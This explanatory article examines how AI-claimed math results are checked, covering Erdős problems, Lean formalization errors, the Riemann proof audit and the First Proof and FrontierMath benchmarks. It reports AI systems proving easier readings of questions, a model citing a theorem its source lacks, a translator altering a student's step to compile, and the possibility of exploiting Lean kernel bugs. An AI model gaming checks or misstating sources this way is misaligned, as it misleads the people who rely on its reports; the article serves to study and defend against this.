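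Even specialists can miss a fault of this kind. Problem 75 is about infinite graphs, networks of points joined by lines, that need uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours. Erdős asked whether every finite part of such a graph can still contain a large set of points with no lines between them. Aletheia answered the question using a theorem from 2020. Another Google model proved a stronger statement that the website also listed, and the team tried to work out from the model's logs whether it had rediscovered or copied a proof from 1982.

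Outside experts then pointed out that the problem on the website was not the one Erdős intended. Bloom had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out a limit on the number of points in the graph. Erdős had stated it correctly in 1982 and in another 1995 paper. The omission matters because the second model's graph has more points than the limit allows. The easier version was still far from trivial, so nothing in the proof suggested that something was wrong.

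### Why systems end up with the easier reading

Feng and colleagues report that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to misinterpret it "in a way that is easiest to answer", even when an expert would immediately see that this reading was not intended. They compare this with specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a task in a way its author did not intend. In a well-known example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game went round in circles collecting points instead.

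Training could produce such a habit. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a grader or a program marks as correct. On a contest problem with a known answer, a model that misreads the question usually loses the reward. But if the grader only checks whether each step of a proof follows from the last, the model can earn the reward by proving an easier statement. This explanation is plausible, but Feng and colleagues offer the comparison as an observation and did not test it by changing how they trained the model.

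Checking an answer after training can have the same weakness. The part of Aletheia that looks for errors approved all 50 answers to unintended questions and all 137 answers with fundamental errors, so it missed errors in reasoning as well as misreadings. Requiring proofs in Lean would have removed the errors in reasoning but not the misreadings.

Clearer wording probably reduces misinterpretation. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research which they had already solved. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on them twice, each time with a different version of Gemini. Experts judged that one of the 12 answers misinterpreted the question, compared with 50 out of 200 in the Erdős study. The mathematicians had written their questions recently and knew what they meant. But the models were also stronger than the one in the Erdős study,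 and 12 answers are very few, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

The one misreading was on problem 5, which the other run solved correctly. Two versions of the same system can therefore read the same text differently. Running a system again and comparing its interpretations of the question is an easy way to find some misreadings, though not those that every run shares.

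#### How a wide search selects for faulty problems

A large share of answers to the wrong question does not require a model that prefers easy readings. It can happen even if the model takes every problem exactly as written. Suppose that a list contains 700 open problems, of which 3% have a fault in the wording that makes them easy. Suppose also that the system solves 90% of the faulty problems and 1% of the others. These numbers are made up, but the calculation shows the effect:

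1. There are 700 × 0.03 = 21 faulty problems, of which the system solves about 19.
2. There are 679 sound problems, of which it solves about 7.
3. It therefore produces about 26 correct proofs, and about 19 of them, or 74%, answer a faulty question.

A problem chosen at random from this list has a 3% chance of being faulty. If the system has solved it, the chance is 74%. A solution is therefore a reason to recheck the problem's wording, and would be even if every proof had passed Lean.

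The result is close to the share that Google DeepMind found, 50 out of 63 (79%), but this does not confirm the made-up numbers. Aletheia answered 50 questions in an unintended sense, more than twice the 21 faulty problems in the example. Either far more than 3% of the website's problems allow an easy reading, or the model also misread problems whose wording was sound, and probably both are true to some extent.

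The faulty share also depends on the system's ability. If the system could solve 10% of the sound problems instead of 1%, it would produce about 68 good answers along with the same 19 faulty ones, and the faulty share would drop to about 22%. Correcting the list would also lower it. The high share in the December study therefore describes one system and one list at one time, and it need not be as high for later systems.

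People who search widely add further selection by choosing which problems to try and which results to announce. Programs can also do some of this selection. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes *AutoMath*, a publicly available program that looks for open problems by itself, queues promising ones, and sends successful attempts on for checking. A program that chooses its own problems can do well by finding those that are easier than they look. This is useful for clearing up neglected questions, but the number of problems solved is then weak evidence of the program's ability on problems that people consider hard.

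Wide searches have also turned up answers that already existed. After people announced AI solutions to problems 281, 333, 397 and 1026 as new, others found earlier solutions in the literature, though the AI's proof for 281 was different. Feng and colleagues say that such duplication is very unusual in work by human mathematicians. They suggest that many of these solutions are so simple that they would have attracted little attention if a person had found them. A model may also reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They found no direct copying in the logs for the solutions they classed as rediscoveries, but they could not rule out this indirect copying.

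### The list since then

Bloom wrote on 2 December 2025 that current AI systems could solve, or add anything new to, almost none of the problems on his site. AI systems then solved problem 729 on 10 January 2026 and problem 401 the next day. Both solutions needed only modifications of the argument for 728, so all three came from essentially one idea.

By early 2026 the site had grown to 1,179 problems, 483 of them listed as solved. Tao set up a public wiki that records what AI contributed to each problem. The wiki helps readers tell new solutions from old ones that an AI system merely found, since a change of status from "open" to "solved" doesn't show the difference.

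Some later results are harder to dismiss as solutions to an easier reading of the problem. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196. Nature reported that the solution, unlike earlier AI solutions, used a strategy that surprised specialists. A new strategy is good evidence that a problem was not trivial, because when a condition is missing, a standard argument is usually enough, as in problem 124.

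Specialists had also worked for decades on the unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May, so there was little doubt about what Erdős had meant. The contrast with problem 124 suggests that misreadings are generally less likely for famous problems, because many readers would have noticed a missing condition. An obscure problem may have had no readers since Erdős wrote it down. By September the problems had also become material for a benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which makes their exact wording more important.

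The easy solutions have also helped improve the list. Each one shows people exactly which condition is missing, so they can repair the statement, as they did for 728, or separate the two versions, as Google DeepMind did for 124. But someone still has to notice the fault, which in the December study took a team of mathematicians several weeks and, for problem 75, the help of outside experts.

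## What a machine-checked proof certifies

Writing a problem in Lean is another translation, and it can introduce errors even when the problem is clearly stated in ordinary language. Following a proof from the source file to the verdict helps show where.

### From source file to verdict

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as an ordinary programming language treats "whole number" as a type and 7 as an object of that type. Checking a proof means checking that the object has that type.

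1. The author writes a statement with its hypotheses and conclusion. Lean fills in details that the text leaves implicit, such as which kind of number each symbol stands for.
2. Each term in the statement has a definition, which relies on other definitions, and so on down to a few basic constructions. Changing one of these changes the theorem, even if its text stays the same.
3. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that build the proof object. Nobody has to trust the tactics, as Jiang and colleagues explain, because the next step checks what they produce.
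4. The kernel goes through the object and confirms that each step follows Lean's rules and that the object has the type in the statement.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof used. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An author can also leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning and lists as an additional axiom.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the proof object proves a particular formal statement from particular axioms. The kernel does not check the theorem's name or the comments around it, so a theorem called "riemann_hypothesis", with an accurate English description of the hypothesis above it, could state only that 1 + 1 = 2.

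Readers can overestimate what Lean has checked. About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, only that it went with the paper.

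Finding out what a formal statement means can also take a lot of reading. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem took two lines, but a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

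Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom could prove it. This is good evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if the list had an extra entry, the claim that every finite simple group is on it would still be true, though slightly weaker, so a proof would not reveal the error.

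### A small statement that goes wrong

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's library assigns values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, 1/0 is 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is also 0.

Mathematicians call a positive whole number almost perfect if its divisors add up to one less than twice the number. For example, 8 is almost perfect because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 = 2 × 8 − 1. Every power of 2 has this property, and an old question is whether any other number does. The claim that none does might look like this in Lean:

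```
theorem almost_perfect (n : ℕ)
    (h : (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = 2 * n - 1) :
    ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 ^ k
```

The hypothesis h is that the divisors of n add up to 2n − 1, and the last line is the conclusion that n is a power of 2. This looks like a faithful translation, but it is false for n = 0:

1. Every positive number divides 0, but Mathlib's set of divisors has to be finite, so Mathlib defines it to be empty for 0. The sum on the left is therefore 0.
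2. On the right, 2 × 0 − 1 would normally be −1, but subtraction stops at zero, so the result is 0.
3. The two sides agree, so 0 satisfies the hypothesis. But 0 is not a power of 2.

An AI system told to settle the question could refute the formal statement in a line or two, and Lean would accept the refutation, but nobody would learn anything about almost perfect numbers from it. Adding the hypothesis that n is positive would fix the statement. Another fix is to avoid subtraction by writing that the sum of the divisors plus 1 equals 2n, which excludes 0 because the equation becomes 1 = 0.

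Other mistakes make a statement trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) A correct version says that there is a point x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x). If the author instead writes that for every y in K there is a point x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), then x can depend on y, and choosing x = y proves the statement for any function. If the author forgets the word "nonempty", the theorem is false, because an empty set has no point at which f could be largest. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements.

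### How often formal statements are wrong

The largest public record of such errors comes from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of problems stated in Lean that Google DeepMind released in May 2025. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, counts 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts by cause.

| Cause | Fixes | Example |
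|---|---|---|
| The author misrepresents the text, for example by omitting a hypothesis | 140 | Erdős problem 944 asks for a graph, but the statement fixed its set of points in advance |
| The author overlooks how Lean represents something | 103 | "All coefficients of the polynomial are odd" included the zero coefficients above its degree |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | 23 | A problem of Ben Green's is meant only for large numbers |
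| The wording changed as people repeated the problem | 15 | Erdős problem 918 required exactly a countable infinity of colours instead of at most that many |
| The author misplaces a bracket or misreads Lean's syntax | 9 | In Erdős problem 1054, a limit applied to the wrong expression |
| The source itself has a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 lacked an upper limit |

In Green's problem, A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers). The Lean version covered every N from 1 up, so the answer was trivially no, because when N = 1 both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The corrected version requires a composite sum only for sufficiently large N.

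The first, second and fifth rows of the table account for 252 of the 291 fixes, or 87%. In these cases the problem was clear in ordinary language and the error arose in translation. Misprints in the sources, which caused much trouble with the Erdős list, led to few of the fixes.

Some errors in a formal statement are harmless. When Aristotle solved problem 124, the statement in the collection included a hypothesis that nobody had intended. The proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without it.

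The number of fixes does not give an error rate, because people can fix a statement twice and nobody can count the errors that remain. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher count of 511 fixes by 2 October 2026, and 3,604 formalized statements in the collection on that date.

An audit of 100 statements from the collection, all already solved or included as tests, gives a better estimate. The auditors found 14 unfaithful statements, which they regard as a minimum. Seven were at least as hard as the intended statement, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. So misformalization would rarely have given a system credit for an easy proof. With open problems, unprovable statements would also be a danger, because a system could refute a false one and report a counterexample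 to a famous conjecture.

Experts working slowly make such mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, in Lean by hand. They reviewed each one in depth and then had AI models audit them. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean versions. It also showed that another seven theorems were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In one of these, an upper bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1, which makes the bound zero even though the number it is supposed to limit is positive. Most of the 50 theorems used definitions that were already in Mathlib, so the error rate could well be higher for mathematics that needs new definitions.

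*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully AI translates mathematical statements into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages, was given 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well-formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these as unfaithful, and most of the human reviewers agreed in 54 cases, so at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong.

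Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the judges' test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until the errors stop may change its meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a related effect in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, so that the dimensions in a product no longer matched, Lean rejected the literal translation, and the system corrected the student's error to make the step compile.

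Newer models do much better on textbook material. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 statements, with one attempt at each. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of the translations that compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only four. AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, did this review, though the team had first compared the method with human judgements. Textbook statements are also short and use standard definitions, so we can't infer from these results how often a model gets a research-level statement wrong.

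### What each check catches

Reading the statement and its definitions can in principle reveal any misformalization, but the reader must know both Lean and the subject. Even a careful team of such readers can miss a fifth of the cases, as happened with the *Annals* theorems. Other checks test the statement without relying on someone to notice a fault by reading it.

One way to check definitions is to prove small facts that should follow if the definitions are right. For the almost perfect numbers, someone could try to prove that 8 satisfies the condition and that 0 does not. The second attempt would fail and expose the error. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or basic facts about definitions. Tests are good at finding errors in extreme cases, such as zero or the empty set, if someone thinks to test those cases.

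Another check is to look for an easy proof of the statement or its negation. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its system for finding Lean proofs, on the collection. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors that an easy proof or disproof "would be a wonderful outcome", because it would reveal a mistake. This check catches trivial statements, such as the one about almost perfect numbers, but not statements that are easier than intended and still hard to settle.

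A person or model can also translate the Lean code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. This should catch a missing hypothesis or a swapped pair of phrases. It can easily miss the subtraction error, because "2 * n - 1" naturally translates to "2n − 1", which matches the original. The translation back can also go wrong, which contributed to four of the 40 unfaithful cases in *LeanSide*.

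Listing the axioms catches gaps and hidden assumptions. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author examined seven AI-written formalizations that had passed the automatic checks and judged three of them unfaithful. One had a "sorry" in its central definition, which a list of axioms would show. The list would not show the faults in the other two. One stated only half of an equivalence, and the other replaced the theorem's probabilities with trivial ones.

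Rechecking the proof with a different program guards against bugs in Lean itself, because independent checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen any do so without being asked. He also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement. A second checker makes the proof more trustworthy but does not check whether the statement is the right one.

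The last safeguard is to have someone other than the prover write the statement, preferably before there is a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes how its benchmark uses a program called Comparator to check that the prover has kept to this statement. Comparator takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof, and requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical in both. Otherwise a system could redefine "prime" to make a conjecture about primes trivial. Comparator also rejects extra axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Fifty of the benchmark's 68 statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, reviewed them.

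OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had the same protection, because Formal Conjectures already contained a Lean version of the official problem. OpenAI proved that version, changing only technical details such as imports and notation, so it could not have made the problem easier by translating it badly. But the formal statement includes the outside force, because statements C and D of the official problem do. Luis Silvestre objected that the official problem was not the important one, and no check of this kind could have answered that objection.

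### AI judges of faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI models can judge translations by comparing the models' judgments with those of three human reviewers. Their rule accepts a translation only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On 59 translations by Aristotle, the rule agreed with the majority of the reviewers 54 times, on 44 of the 46 translations it accepted and 10 of the 13 it rejected. Any two reviewers gave the same answer in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the pair.

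The judges therefore agreed with the reviewers about as much as the reviewers agreed with one another. But requiring two judges added little protection, since Gemini accepted almost 99% of what GPT-5.2 accepted. A judge also becomes less useful when the translator is the stronger model. Of the 54 translations by newer models that GPT-5.2 rejected, the later review found no translation error in 50.

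Different models may also miss the same errors. For this reason *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that translates whole textbooks and papers into Lean, uses AI reviewers to sort the statements but relies on a human expert to approve them. The expert found nothing to correct. The *Annals* project used AI after the human review, and a person then examined each objection. That order seems better when the stakes are high, because a false alarm takes little time to check and the AI found 11 real errors that the experts had missed.

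### The examination of the Riemann proof

All these checks applied to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude and released in November. As Tao noted that day, the proof existed only in Lean, with no accompanying paper. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about such a proof, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does the proof exploit a flaw in the kernel? Programs can answer the last three, but the first needs a human reader.

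#### The statement

The reader had only one sentence to read, Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis: whenever ζ(s) = 0, s has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

The exception for even numbers covers the well-understood zeros. The exception for s = 1 is there because of division by zero. The zeta function becomes infinite at 1, so it has no value there, but in Lean it must have one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built the function from a formula that includes 1/(1 − s). At s = 1, Lean evaluates this term as 1/0 = 0, which gives the function a value of about −0.977.

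Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, reports that Loeffler's first version did not exclude s = 1, and that Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is not 0, so the two versions are equivalent, and Lean can prove that they are.

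Alpöge's release also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are like the zeta function, except that a repeating pattern of coefficients multiplies the terms 1/nˢ. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Mathlib defines the functions, but the statements about them came with the release, so those statements had not had years of scrutiny.

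The main statement is that any zero whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Artificial Wasteland changed the conditions one at a time and proved in Lean what would follow. The word "strictly" is essential because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0, and including them would make the statement false. The range also doesn't leave out any zeros that the hypothesis is about, which would have been a more worrying error. Older theorems show that there are no zeros with real part 1 or more, and the ones with real part 0 or less are well understood.

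#### The proof

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a log of machine checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also exported the proof to a single data file of about 62 gigabytes. Checking the exported file avoids a risk with Lean source code, which can run programs while it compiles and so could in theory interfere with its own verification. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export.

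Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug Trail of Bits had found, so the independent checkers mattered. A checker called nanoda, written in a different programming language, accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Breitner's con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. It also compared the five theorems with a separate file containing only their statements and confirmed that they matched. Older copies of con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", which is different from finding an error.

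The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement comes from Mathlib. For the generalized version, readers have to rely on other people who have examined the release's statements. One is Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, whose *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* links to an explanation of why each of the five theorems is stated correctly. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun, so this is less of a conflict of interest than it sounds.

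On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof whose shortest edition has about 76,000 lines. By the next day, six kernels had accepted it in Rubinstein's tests. Its five statements are worded identically to those in the original, but it uses a different version of Mathlib, where some underlying definitions have changed. Sutherland found no difference in the top-level definitions but had not formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland's 32 small theorems about the statements hold in both versions, which makes an important difference unlikely.

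## Checking a claim made in ordinary language

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language, and so do many AI systems. Without a formal statement, readers have to judge whether a proof is right and whether it answers the right question. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) identifies five questions that a journal editor implicitly asks a referee, the specialist who reviews a paper before publication. A proof checker can answer the question about correctness and part of another. Referees are least able to guarantee correctness when a proof is long.

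A referee can more easily spot when an AI system has answered the wrong question if someone wrote down and solved the intended question before the system started work.

### First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) is the set of ten research questions that Google DeepMind gave to Aletheia. The eleven mathematicians who wrote it had an unpublished proof of at most five pages for each question. In February 2026 they posted the answers online in encrypted form, let the public work on the questions for a week, and then released the solutions. Encryption kept AI systems from copying the answers and committed the mathematicians to their own answers before they saw anyone else's.

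Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the entries or checked how much people had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. The mathematicians warned against treating this first list as a benchmark.

The second round, in May and June 2026, was much stricter. As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organizers ran all the tests themselves:

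1. Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote down in advance what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was.
2. They tried the problems on several public AI models. The organizers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.
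3. A specialist checked each human solution.
4. Each AI system had one attempt at the ten chosen problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
5. Two or three specialists graded each answer without knowing which system had written it.

An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if it was so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations alone.

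Three of the four systems were harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
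| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
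| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | about $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got "six or seven" problems basically right. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, but server errors stopped it from answering problem 6. The organizers thought it would plausibly have passed that one too, because the model it mainly relies on did. Technical faults also disrupted Momus's run.

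#### Answers to a different question

The referees faulted three answers for not addressing the problem. On problem 4, Moonshot proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Both referees of Moonshot's answer to problem 10 found that it did not solve the problem posed. Momus invented a definition of the property it was supposed to prove in problem 10, so its argument was about a different property.

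Two of ChatGPT's failures were harder to see because the final statements looked right. Each proof depended on a claim that the cited source does not support. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem practically the same as the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere.

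An answer could pass without being complete. Problem 3 concerns a weighted sum of coin flips, where the weights add up to 1 and each coin comes up heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The human proof covers only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and the contributors suspected that the claim is true up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that the claim fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. All three referees passed this answer because it was correct and partly new. But neither the system nor the contributors settled every p, so calling problem 3 "solved" is an overstatement.

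Problem 2 was itself a variant of a theorem by Richard Schwartz, who had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. To prevent anyone from simply citing that theorem, his problem for First Proof asked for a similar result about bands made of flat triangles whose edges may stretch or shrink. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil and Moonshot reused the labels in his proof without citing it. Momus cited the original theorem as if it settled the new problem, but the theorem covers only smooth bands.

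#### Where the referees disagreed

When referees disagreed, it was mostly about how serious a flaw was. One called ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 essentially flawless, and another asked for minor revisions. The longest debate was over ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which relied on a supposedly known fact that nobody had published. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They struggled to decide whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, though it would fail under either verdict.

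Researchers have since used the referees' reports to test AI proof checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test that includes only answers the referees agreed on and leaves out one of the four systems because its proofs had so many errors. This makes the labels reliable, but doing well on the test does not show that a checker could handle a disputed case like problem 8.

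#### The third round

The organizers ran a third round in October 2026, using problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and wrong answers could lose points, which discouraged submitting doubtful proofs. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean, another harness, solved four, and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

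Separate scores also show weaknesses that a count of solved problems does not. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. The results suggest rapid progress since June, but the increase does not measure it exactly because the problems, the permitted proof length and the grading all changed.

### Problems that nobody has solved

First Proof's organizers know that each problem can be solved in a few pages. The research group Epoch AI tests systems on problems without known solutions, which is closer to what companies announce but harder to grade.

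#### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Professional mathematicians contributed the 50 problems in this set. Each one requires an answer that a program can check, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, and Epoch AI has a separate program, called a verifier, for each problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the group runs each model four times on every problem and adds a success to its main chart only after a mathematician confirms it.

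The confirmation matters because a verifier can be wrong, just as a formal statement can. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. Some verifiers also accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. If the object a problem asks for does not exist, no system can solve the problem, even by proving that the object does not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in the set ask for an object that does not exist.

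The first problem solved by AI was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. Brian had rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest grade in the set, and predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal. After seeing the AI's solution, he planned to write it up for publication, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. His rating is more convincing because he made it before anyone had a result to promote.

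Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and its *Open Problems* names OpenAI as the only buyer so far. A buyer can test many candidate answers in private, so if it announced a solution, readers could not tell from the announcement alone how many attempts had failed.

#### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in this set from 652 open problems on his website. Either a proof or a disproof of each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Specialists had also given most of the problems a lot of attention. Systems must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

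When a problem had several readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. An earlier experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues shows why this helps. They ran an AI system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine statements belonging to seven problems. By Bloom's count, it clearly solved only four of the seven. Problem 741, for example, asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of whole numbers it contains. This share can keep rising and falling as one counts higher, so mathematicians use several definitions of density. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

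On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

GPT-6 Astra settled three more in attempts that broke these rules or cost too much. One was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem." It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set's largest number could be smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the benchmark run, but the attempt cost $405, too much to count toward the official score. So "two of 68" is accurate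 for the official score and "five of 68" for all attempts. The computing for all attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

### Checks after the announcement

Most announcements are not part of a test with rules fixed in advance, so other people have to check them afterwards. They can find errors quickly. Leech and colleagues noted that within four days of OpenAI's October release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

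#### Searching the literature

Even the person who posed a problem may not know that someone has answered it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem from another part of FrontierMath, where the answers are known but hard to find. GPT-5.4 appeared to avoid much of the intended work by using a 2011 preprint unknown to the problem's author.

Searching for a claim's own words can miss an earlier result that uses different ones. In First Proof's problem 3, ProofCouncil reduced the question about coin flips to one about colourings. It did not identify this as an instance of a conjecture about sums that specialists had studied for almost 40 years. If it had, it could have used a published partial solution to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the human proof does.

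#### Asking the person who posed the problem

Asking the person who posed a problem is the most direct way to compare its official statement with what was intended. Brian could also say what the answer was worth. Erdős has died, so for his questions readers depend on his other papers and on specialists such as Bloom.

#### Reviewing each step with AI

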